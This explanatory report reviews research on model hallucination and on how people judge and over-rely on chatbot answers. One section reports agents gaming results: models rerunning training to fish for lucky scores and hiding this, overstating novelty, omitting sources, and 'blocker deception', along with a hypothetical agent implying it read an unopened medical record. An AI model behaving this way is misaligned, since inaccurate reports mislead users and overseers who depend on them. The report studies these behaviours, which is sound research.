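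Post-training can make this worse if developers grade only for correct answers. Suppose a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses will score higher than one that admits ignorance. Reinforcement learning with this grading will favour guessing, and so will a company that chooses between models by their accuracy on a benchmark.

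A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs k points, and p is the chance of being right, a guess is worth

p − k(1 − p)

on average. This is above zero only when p is greater than k / (1 + k). With a penalty of three points, a model gains by answering only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right. The penalty has to suit the use, because a high one will also make a model withhold many correct answers.

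When a model guesses at a name, date or reference, it may invent a fact, an error that researchers often call a hallucination. For example, lawyers have cited invented court cases in legal filings. Such errors are hard to spot because a model can write an invented reference in the same style as a real one.

Questions with a false assumption tend to cause this kind of error, since the right response is to reject the question. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 8% of wrong tries were cases where a model accepted a false assumption or answered the familiar version of an altered puzzle. People also make this mistake. When Kelly and colleagues asked about an event that never happened, three out of four people named a real treaty.

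### When a model misreports its own work

An agent's final report can also be misleading, even if every sentence in it is true. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a new way of training language models. The goal was to match the improvement from a method that human researchers had recently published, which the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time.

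Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a good score by luck. For example, if scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average.

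Records of the models' work show that both had recognised the reruns would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model with higher scores. Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, while Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also presented the methods as newer than they were, although the models' reasoning showed that the models had drawn on existing work.

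Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were deliberately cheating, confused or behaving incoherently. The task was also unusually likely to encourage cheating, because it required an improvement that the models could not find. But similar problems appeared in a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. It got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had probably seen in training, and its write-up did not mention the original.

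Omissions also occur in more ordinary work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions, so the harness affects the candor of a model's reports as well as the quality of its work.

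Suppose the traveller with the swollen calf asks an agent to check their medical record for earlier blood clots. The agent can't open the file but replies that it sees no particular cause for concern. The traveller would probably assume the agent had read the record and found nothing. A more capable model would mislead the traveller in the same way if it gave that reply whenever it couldn't open the file.

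The value of a report of success depends on how often the agent succeeds and on what it writes when it fails. Let s be the share of tasks it completes, and m the share of its failures that it presents as successes. If it reports all its real successes, the share of success reports that are true is

s / (s + (1 − s)m)

If an agent completes 80% of its tasks and reports half of its failures as successes, 89% of its success reports are true. On harder tasks, where it completes only 40% but still misreports half of its failures, the figure drops to 57%. If it reports every failure as a success, its reports contain no information about which tasks it completed.

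Checking the result directly avoids this problem, but it can take as much expertise as the original work. Checking a record of the agent's actions is sometimes easier, and the record will include a failed attempt to open a file even if the final message omits it. Epoch AI's researchers had such a record, so they could see why Sol had repeated its training runs. Someone who received only Sol's write-up would not have known about the extra runs.

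## How people estimate a model's reliability

Most users see only a model's answer, with no record of its work, so they have to judge whether the answer is right from its wording and their earlier experience with the model. In experiments with models from 2022 to 2024, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. But strange mistakes could also put people off a chatbot that was usually accurate.

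### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

A user can be too confident in a model's answers overall, or confident in the wrong ones. In this invented example, a model answers five questions. The third column gives the probability, normally hidden from users, that the model assigns to its answer. The last column gives a user's estimate, after reading the answer, of the chance that it is right.

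| Answer | Right? | Model's confidence | User's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 90% | 75% |
| 2 | Yes | 80% | 95% |
| 3 | Yes | 50% | 85% |
| 4 | No | 60% | 90% |
| 5 | No | 20% | 80% |

The model gets 60% of the answers right, and its confidence also averages 60%. The user's confidence averages 85%, which is 25 points too high. The calibration gap is the difference between the user's error and the model's, here 25 − 0 = 25 points.

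To measure discrimination, we compare every right answer with every wrong one and calculate the share of pairs in which the right answer received more confidence. Researchers call this share the AUC (area under the curve). For example, three right answers and two wrong ones make six pairs. The model's confidence is higher for the right answer in five pairs, so its AUC is 0.83. The user's confidence is higher for the right answer in three, so the user's AUC is 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The discrimination gap is the difference between the two AUCs, which is 0.33 here.

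A warning that the model is often wrong might lead the user to lower all five estimates by 25 points. That would close the calibration gap, but the user still wouldn't know which answers to check.

### Confidence in three models' answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured both gaps with 301 people in the United States. Each person read 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

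When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78 on the same kinds of question, so it contained useful information about the models' mistakes that was missing from their explanations. People also overestimated the models' accuracy. For GPT-3.5, people's confidence differed from the actual accuracy by about 29 points on average, and the difference was almost the same for people who considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject.

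The choice of questions probably made the calibration gap larger than it would be in everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone who expected a more ordinary mix would have overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions explains poor discrimination less well, since a wide range of difficulty should make it easier to guess which answers are wrong.

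In a second experiment, the models began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. For all three models, people had more confidence in answers that were worded with more certainty. They also had more confidence in longer explanations, which for GPT-3.5 typically had 115 words, compared with 34 for short ones. But the extra text did not help people spot mistakes. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

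These results suggest that making the wording match the model's internal confidence would help. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as those for answers that began "I am not sure" when the model's confidence was low. Both gaps narrowed in that subset. However, no participant received matched wording throughout, so we don't know how people would respond once they were used to it. The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because most knew too little about the subjects to correct a doubtful answer.

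Even if a model conveyed its confidence perfectly, users could tell its correct answers from its wrong ones only as well as that confidence separates them. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews earlier measurements and finds AUCs for this mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In one of its examples, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to cut its errors to 5%.

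### From one answer to the next question

Nobody can test a model on everything, so people generalise from the answers they have seen. If a colleague can solve a calculus problem, we can safely assume they can add. The same reasoning could mislead a traveller with a swollen calf who sees a chatbot explain clearly how blood clots form and concludes that it would recognise a clot from a vague description of symptoms.

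Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied these inferences about the models of that time. They asked people how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked for their estimate again. They collected 18,972 responses, using questions from 79 kinds of task. For most random pairs of questions, people sensibly left their estimate unchanged.

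Other inferences were wrong. People who saw a correct answer to a question about consumption and saving became more confident that the model could do a simple sum, but Llama-2 70B answered the question correctly and got the sum wrong. The same model correctly identified a player's position at the end of one football match but failed on an almost identical question about another match.

Because of such inferences, a better model can make more mistakes in use. In an example from the same study, model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler calculus of one variable. A user who understands model A's limits gives it only arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. The user of model B sees it solve an advanced problem and assumes that it can do all mathematics. If the user gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its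 answers will be wrong. In symbols, the accuracy that a user experiences is

Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

where h is the share of the user's questions that are question x, given what the user believes about model f, and t is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A benchmark measures t on fixed questions and leaves out the effect of beliefs on h.

Vafa and colleagues also scored eight models on how well their answers matched people's expectations, where 1 is a perfect match. When misplaced confidence and misplaced doubt counted equally, GPT-4 came first with 0.569. When the scoring represented a user who needs to be 99% sure, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, but the best model scored only 0.392. This small gap is weak evidence that more capable models are worse when mistakes are serious, especially since the scores come from 500 pairs of questions and a program that predicted people's beliefs.

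In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found that one way people judge AI is to assume that whatever is hard for people is hard for AI. They gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) 414 school mathematics problems. It solved 82%, while the average person solved 67%, but it was about as likely to fail on problems that people find easy as on those they find hard. Participants still expected it to do worse on the hard ones, though their estimates fell with difficulty about half as steeply as their estimates for another person. They also lost more confidence when it failed an easy problem than a hard one.

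In a further experiment, people chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or to the AI, and saw each time whether their choice had succeeded. Humans succeeded on 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of both. The best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of people ended up choosing it for both kinds. When Dreyfuss and Raux presented it as a "black box", only 15% did.

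A later test did not clearly find that errors on easy tasks reduce people's reliance on a tool more than errors on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors, all on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. People then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, which earned them 50 cents if the tool succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. They were 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 after errors on complex ones, a difference too small to rule out chance. The diagrams had only three to seven boxes, so perhaps an error on a simple one did not seem especially strange.

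### Logic problems with ChatGPT

People who work with a model also have to judge how good their joint work is. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, a study led from Aalto University in Finland, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, was open beside each problem, and participants had to send it at least one message.

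| | Average out of 20 |
|---|---|
| People without AI (3,543 people in an earlier study) | 9.5 |
| People with ChatGPT | 13.0 |
| ChatGPT alone | 13.7 |
| What people thought they had scored with ChatGPT | 16.5 |
| What people thought ChatGPT would have scored alone | 17.7 |

The last row is the most direct evidence of what people thought of the model, and its figure is four points too high. A few participants must have entered impossible guesses above 20, because the guesses varied more than guesses between 0 and 20 could. In the groups without such extreme values, the average guess was still about 18.

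People did not become more cautious after working through the problems. They expected to score 16.0 with ChatGPT before they began and thought they had scored 16.5 when they finished. Their estimate of ChatGPT's own score also rose. Their confidence in single answers averaged 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong, so it was a poor guide to which answers to recheck. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most people rarely sent more than one message per problem, and many copied in the question and accepted the result.

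Some of the overestimation may be ordinary overconfidence. The participants thought they would have scored 11.6 without ChatGPT, about two points more than people in the earlier study had scored. A second experiment, with 452 people, offered a bonus for accurate estimates and included a group that worked without AI. Dolan (2025) reports in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* that the ChatGPT users still overestimated their scores despite the bonus, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain this.

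The study is best known for its findings on AI literacy, meaning knowledge of how AI works and how to use it. People who reported more technical understanding overestimated their scores more, but the correlation was only 0.21, so technical understanding accounted for about 4% of the variation in overestimation between people. The other two parts of the questionnaire, on appraising AI critically and using it in practice, had no clear connection with overestimation. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, summarized the findings as "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", which is a stronger claim than the data support.

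Participants also rated their own literacy, so the questionnaire may partly measure self-confidence. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that students' ratings of their own AI skills predicted neither how they managed their use of a language model nor how well they did. The Aalto result is therefore evidence that feeling knowledgeable about AI does not prevent overestimation. Finding out whether actual knowledge helps would require testing what participants know.

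### Fluency, length, warmth and sources

A cue is useful only if it differs between right and wrong answers. Fluency can be informative when talking with a person, because people often hesitate when they don't know a subject. A language model usually writes fluently whether it is right or wrong. According to Dolan, the Aalto researchers also warned that a smooth explanation can make readers feel they have understood more than they have.

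In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but did not help them find mistakes. The researchers suggest two reasons why models explain wrong answers so convincingly. First, people who rate answers during training tend to prefer long, detailed ones, so models learn to write them. Second, a model chooses its answer and then produces text that fits it, much as a person may find more reasons for a choice after making it.

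Expressions of doubt are a more promising sign of reliability, because they can track accuracy if they depend on the model's internal confidence. But their absence is weak evidence that an answer is correct, since most of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* contained none.

A warm tone has no obvious connection with accuracy, and its effect on people's confidence in a model is less certain than the effect of length. The closest evidence here is an experiment in which Dreyfuss and Raux gave the AI a name and a typing effect. These changes made people more likely to overuse the AI, but the experiment did not vary how friendly it was.

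Cited sources are the most useful of these cues if the reader can open them. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 489,283 exchanges between people and chatbots from 2023 to 2025. Among answers with a checkable claim, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The first figure is probably too high because about a third of the phrases the software flagged were not real appeals to authority. The second may be too low if the saved conversations lost links that users had seen. Even so, appeals to authority were far more common than links.

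If a chatbot tells the traveller that "medical guidelines" recommend rest for a swollen calf but gives no link, the traveller can't tell whether the guideline exists or whether it concerns a pulled muscle. Biswas and Lin did not measure whether answers with links were more accurate. They cite earlier experiments in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers, and others in which citations increased trust even though the source barely supported the claim. A link is therefore little more useful than a mention of "experts" if nobody opens it.

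Users asked for evidence or disputed the answer in 28.7% of the exchanges in which they replied to a checkable claim. The true rate of checking is probably higher, since the records don't include checks made elsewhere. But Biswas and Lin also count "Are you sure?" as a check, even though the user is only asking the model that made the claim.

### What people say and what they do

People don't always use AI the way they say they would. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked one group whether they would rather do a set of short tasks alone or with AI, and had another group do the tasks with a chatbot available. The first group chose AI for 33% of the tasks, while the second used it for 47%. The gap was wider on the easier tasks (20% versus 38%). On five very simple tasks, including the sum 27 + 56, about 2% of people said they would use AI, but between 21%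 and 54% of those who did the tasks used it.

In a separate experiment, people expected AI to save them an average of 56 seconds per task, but it saved about 8. On the easier tasks it made them 10 seconds slower, mostly because writing a message takes time. Experience within a session did not correct the mistake. People who had just done two tasks with AI were more inclined to think it saved time than people who had worked alone, and they used it for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% for the other group.

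People may use a chatbot without trusting it, for example to add two numbers simply because it is there. Yu and colleagues also compared different groups of people, so they couldn't measure how far any one person misjudged their own habits. But their results are a good reason not to infer behaviour from surveys. The diagram experiment also supports this caution. People's stated expectations of AI fell slightly more after errors on simple diagrams than after errors on complex ones, but their bids did not clearly differ.

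A person can distrust AI in general and still believe a chatbot's answer, partly because these are judgements about different things. A survey question about trust in AI may bring to mind lost jobs, surveillance or the companies that build the models, which have little to do with whether a chatbot has converted a recipe correctly. Lee and See's distinction between trust in a specific function and an overall impression applies here, and either can be more favourable than the other.

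People can also hold both beliefs when the two can't both be accurate. Someone may think that a chatbot gets three answers in ten wrong, yet feel 90% sure of every answer. They may expect wrong answers to look wrong, and so think that an answer that looks fine is probably correct. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants recognised wrong answers only slightly better than chance (an AUC of about 0.6). This may be why a general warning that "AI can make mistakes" has little effect on how people judge a particular answer, though these experiments did not test such warnings.

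### Undertrust and outdated estimates

People can also give up on a model too easily. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions and whose answers are mostly very useful. They showed 905 current or expectant parents some of its real mistakes, which were all equally useless, though some were more understandable. For example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat doesn't help but is at least about car seats, while an answer about brands of baby food seems absurd.

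The absurd mistakes reduced people's estimates of Dewey's performance by 80% more than the understandable ones did. Afterwards, 39% of the people who had seen absurd mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Only 1.3% went on to use Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the others. Confusing car seats with baby food would suggest a serious problem in a person, but it was weak evidence about the quality of this chatbot's other answers. The participants saw only mistakes, so the experiment couldn't measure how quickly a run of good answers would have restored their trust.

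The bids in the diagram experiment may be another sign of undertrust. When the tool's errors fell from five in ten to one in ten, people's bids rose by only 6 cents, although each attempt was worth 20 cents more if past errors were a guide to future ones. Caution with money could explain part of this gap, and so could people's doubts about their own skill, because they had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves.

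Estimates that were too high for an old model may be too low for a new one. In the Aalto study, people guessed that ChatGPT would solve 17.7 of the 20 problems, but it solved 13.7. If a newer model solved 19, the same guess would be an underestimate. The experiments on people's confidence used models up to GPT-4o, so their findings of overtrust may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

People with outdated beliefs about models may underrate them on some tasks and overrate them on others. ChatGPT was once notorious for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A user who remembers that may underrate a current model's arithmetic but trust its description of a photograph, even though misread images caused most of the errors in *Humanity's First Exam*. Better models also don't remove the problem of telling right answers from wrong ones. If three answers in 100 are wrong and look like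 the other 97, a user who estimates the error rate accurately still can't pick them out.

Dreyfuss and Raux also have a mathematical model of what happens as AI improves. It predicts that people who judge AI by human standards will adopt it too late, because they give too much weight to its mistakes on easy tasks. Once they adopt it, they will use it even for tasks that humans do better. Researchers could test both predictions by asking the same people to estimate the scores of successive models on the same questions.

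## When people follow wrong advice, and what reduces it

A mistaken belief about a model does harm mainly when someone acts on one of its wrong answers. In several experiments from 2024 to 2026, people accepted roughly 70% to 80% of the wrong answers they saw. We can't tell from this rate whether they would have done better without the model. Some remedies that lower the rate also make people reject good advice.

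### Two rates and a final score

The overreliance rate is the share of a model's wrong answers that a person accepts. The underreliance rate is the share of its right answers that the person rejects. Suppose a model is right on 85 of 100 questions, and a person working alone would be right on 60. The person reviews the model's answers, with these results:

| | Model right (85) | Model wrong (15) |
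|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | 80, all right | 12, all wrong |
| Person rejects | 5, all now wrong | 3, of which 2 now right |

The overreliance rate is 12/15, or 80%, and the underreliance rate is 5/85, or about 6%. The final score is 80 + 2 = 82, far better than the 60 the person would have scored alone, despite the high overreliance rate. But it is three points lower than if the person had accepted every answer, because they changed five right answers to wrong ones and corrected only two wrong ones.

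Let a be the share of the model's answers that are right, o the overreliance rate, u the underreliance rate, and c the share of caught errors that the person manages to correct. If everyone who rejects a right answer ends up with a wrong one, the final accuracy is

a(1 − u) + (1 − a)(1 − o)c

If a warning halves the overreliance rate to 40%, the person catches nine errors and corrects six of them. The score then rises to 86 if nothing else changes. But if the warning also leads them to reject 15 right answers instead of five, the score falls to 76. The warning might still be worth having if missing an error would be especially dangerous, as it could be for the traveller with a possible blood clot.

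Underreliance lowers accuracy more as models improve. If the model is right 95 times in 100 and the original two rates still hold, the person is right about 90 times, five fewer than if they accepted every answer.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own judgement. They distinguish this from deliberately handing over a limited task, such as using a calculator to do a sum.

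Their experiments used seven puzzles that each have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants worked alone, while others could consult a chat assistant running GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time.

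In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, people working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the assistant solved 71.0% when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

The 80% figure overstates the assistant's influence. People working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, presumably often with the same tempting answer, so some of the people counted as following the assistant would have made the mistake anyway. The 14-point drop in accuracy, from 45.8% to 31.5%, is a better measure of the harm. "Surrender" also describes a state of mind that the experiment did not observe, since people who checked the assistant's reasoning and missed the flaw were counted together with people who never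 checked it.

Access to the assistant raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. People were more likely to follow its mistakes if they said they trusted AI more, and less likely if they did better on a short intelligence test. In a second experiment, a 30-second time limit lowered scores with and without the assistant, but had no clear effect on how well people told its good advice from bad.

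Across the three experiments, which involved 1,372 people, those who consulted the assistant and got a wrong answer followed it 73% of the time. They rejected it and solved the puzzle 20% of the time, and rejected it but still failed 7% of the time. So when people rejected a wrong answer, they found the right one about three-quarters of the time. That share would probably be much lower for medical or legal questions, which most people can't work out for themselves.

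### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A person who is unsure can also decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether access to AI changes how often people do this. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. The researchers chose questions that the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

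The table gives the share of questions on which people withheld an answer. Withheld answers include blanks and random typing as well as "I don't know". In the columns with money at stake, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and withholding cost nothing.

| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live model | 36% | 6% | – | – |
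| 1b: recorded answers | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: people also rate their confidence | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminder of the payment at every question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: advice appears without a request | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Without money at stake, people with AI answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers they would have given on their own. Their average confidence was 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without AI.

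In the second experiment, people with AI and money at stake put their confidence at about 74, well above the 50 needed to make answering worthwhile, so answering made sense by their own estimate, and their mistake was believing the advice. In the fourth experiment, people with AI would have lost about 6.5 cents per question on average, compared with less than one cent for people without it. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people gave up "I don't know" because they trusted the AI, because having an answer available made committing to one seem less risky, or because fluent text stopped them from noticing their doubts.

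The drop in "I don't know" answers is harmful here only because the advice was wrong. If an assistant is usually right, its users should answer "I don't know" less often. The researchers did not test how people behave with such an assistant. They did test GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the questions, and these models were often right on all but the hardest one. Someone using them would have been misled much less often.

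### Copying and checking

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded what people do on screen before they accept a chatbot's mistakes. The 77 participants used a chatbot based on GPT-4 to rank survival equipment, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen, while a browser extension logged their clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting. The researchers planted errors in the chatbot's answers, including 11 in the summary and 20 in the travel advice, and measured how far these errors affected people's finished work.

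In the travel task, people who kept more of the errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who kept fewer pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text afterwards. In the ranking task, the more reliant people switched back to the chatbot for almost every item, while the less reliant read its answer and then finished the ranking themselves. Less reliant people also tended to read the task closely before turning to the chatbot, and one reported having "a rough outline in my mind" at that point.

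Hesitating was not enough to protect people from wrong advice. In one group of nine, people paused for a long time, questioned the chatbot and then accepted its wrong answer. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to defend its errors with plausible reasons, so asking it for confirmation could not help.

These patterns come from small groups, and they don't show that copying causes errors. The researchers designed the tasks so that people would need the chatbot to finish within 15 minutes, and told them their pay might be reduced if they didn't use it. Copying was sensible under those conditions. It also saves time when the text is right, so software that flagged every paste would often interrupt people for no reason.

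Whether people check an answer seems to depend more on the person than on the answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 answered correctly half the time, and people could open a web search with one click. Of the 199, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong. Biswas and Lin studied records of real conversations and similarly found that objections and requests for evidence were concentrated in some of them.

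Some people in the experiment also relied on the chatbot too little. Those who thought a question was too hard for it were more likely to reject its answer, which helped them when it was wrong and hurt them when it was right. Visiting ordinary websites wasn't clearly linked to accuracy, while people who consulted another AI source were somewhat more accurate. This doesn't show that a second AI system is a better check than a website, because people chose their own sources and the researchers had picked questions on which many websites give conflicting or partly correct information.

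Half of the participants used a warm version of the chatbot, which used emojis and began its answers with "Amazing question!" After adjustment for other differences, the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm version. The increase for right answers was almost as large, although it narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth therefore probably makes people more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, not just less able to spot its mistakes. Warmth had no clear effect on checking, or on people's accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because some who agreed with the warm chatbot would otherwise have picked a different wrong option.

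### What planted errors can and can't show

In all of these experiments, the researchers planted errors or chose questions that the model would get wrong. The main objection to such designs is that they measure how often people accept errors, not whether access to a model leaves people worse off. Few people would keep using a chatbot that was wrong half the time. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time and a user can't tell which answers are wrong, the user does best to accept them all, even though this gives an overreliance rate of 100%.

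The objection is a good reason not to treat the headline rates as estimates of everyday harm. But the experiments can still show the effect of wrong advice, because researchers randomly chose who received it. They can also show how selectively people follow advice. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people followed 93% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, so they could tell the two apart only slightly.

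The same data give a rough estimate of the net effect. The assistant was right about half of the time, and people who had access to it solved an average of (71.0 + 31.5)/2, or about 51% of the puzzles. This is five points more than people scored alone. If the assistant is right on a share q of the puzzles, access to it breaks even when

71.0q + 31.5(1 − q) = 45.8

which gives a q of about 0.36. At 85% reliability, people would score about 65%, well above their unaided score but far below the assistant's own 85%. Part of that shortfall would come from puzzles on which they never opened the chat.

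This calculation assumes that people behave the same way however reliable the assistant is, and they probably don't. They might check even less if they rarely saw a mistake, or consult the assistant more often once it proved useful. The same estimate can't be made for the film questions, because the advice was almost never right.

### Rewards and feedback

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some people 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a $20 lottery, and told them after every puzzle whether they had solved it. Each person also worked on one puzzle without the assistant.

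| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Puzzles solved, assistant right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Puzzles solved, assistant wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Puzzles solved without the assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |

With the reward and feedback, people rejected more than twice as much of the wrong advice and followed slightly more of the right advice, so there was no sign of greater underreliance. But much of the improvement came from people trying harder at the puzzles in general. They still did about 19 points worse with wrong advice than on the unaided puzzle, compared with about 12 points worse for people without the reward and feedback. Each person did only one unaided puzzle, so it is unclear whether that difference is real.

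In the film experiments, the 10-cent payments had smaller effects. They raised the share of right answers among people with access to AI by five to seven percentage points, to between 14% and 17%. People also asked for advice less often, for example on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Since the advice was nearly always wrong, the experiments can't show whether the payments would have made people ignore good advice too.

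Feedback is harder to reproduce outside a laboratory than incentives are. The traveller has a much stronger incentive than 20 cents to be right about a blood clot, but nobody tells them after each message whether the chatbot's answer was correct.

### Warnings and expressions of uncertainty

Many chatbots carry a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared such a notice with two other ways to reduce reliance on wrong advice. They asked 400 people to solve two logic problems from the US law school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was randomly good or bad, and then answered again.

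This design let the researchers leave out cases where the person and the model already agreed. For the rest, they calculated

(good advice followed) / (good advice followed + good advice ignored)

and the corresponding share for bad advice. A useful remedy raises the first share or lowers the second, without undoing the gain on the other.

On the logic problems, a notice asking people to verify the information did both. It was the only remedy that significantly improved reliance overall, though it had no such effect on the jars. Each person saw it only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that users may learn to ignore it if they see it more often. Another group saw the words the model was least sure of highlighted in red or pink. This led people to keep their own answer more often when the advice on the logic problems was bad, but it also made them less willing to adopt good advice in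 full on the jars.

Highlighting can also increase agreement. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each reasoning step, a third saw shading on individual words, and a comparison group saw no uncertainty information.

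Shading on words made people agree with the model more, perhaps because the unshaded words looked more certain by contrast. The other two displays lowered people's confidence in their own answers without raising agreement. Scores for each step also made people less likely to search the web or open the links, as if the scores were a substitute for checking. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The researchers used the model's own estimates, and better calibrated ones might have helped more.

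A model can also express doubt through its wording, and in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, this wording affected people's confidence. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that training can discourage such phrases, because the people who rate answers often prefer confident ones. But if a model expresses doubt about answers that are mostly right, people will rely on them too little.

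### Explanations, sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested how explanations and sources affected 308 people's reliance on a model's answers. Each person answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An imaginary model called Theta answered half of them correctly. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

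The last two columns of the table show people's average score in the experiment and what that score would be if people behaved the same way but the model were right 85% of the time.

| Added to the answer | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Minutes per question | Score, model 50% right | Score, model 85% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | 78% | 1.0 | 45% | 60% |
| Explanation | 22% | 83% | 1.1 | 48% | 69% |
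| Sources | 27% | 68% | 1.3 | 53% | 67% |
| Both | 20% | 77% | 1.4 | 52% | 71% |

An explanation made people accept more wrong answers but reject fewer right ones. Researchers often describe explanations as a risk because of the first effect, but the second matters more when the model is usually right. If the model were right 85% of the time, people would score slightly higher with explanations alone than with sources alone. Sources were the only addition that clearly reduced both kinds of error, and they added about 20 seconds per question.

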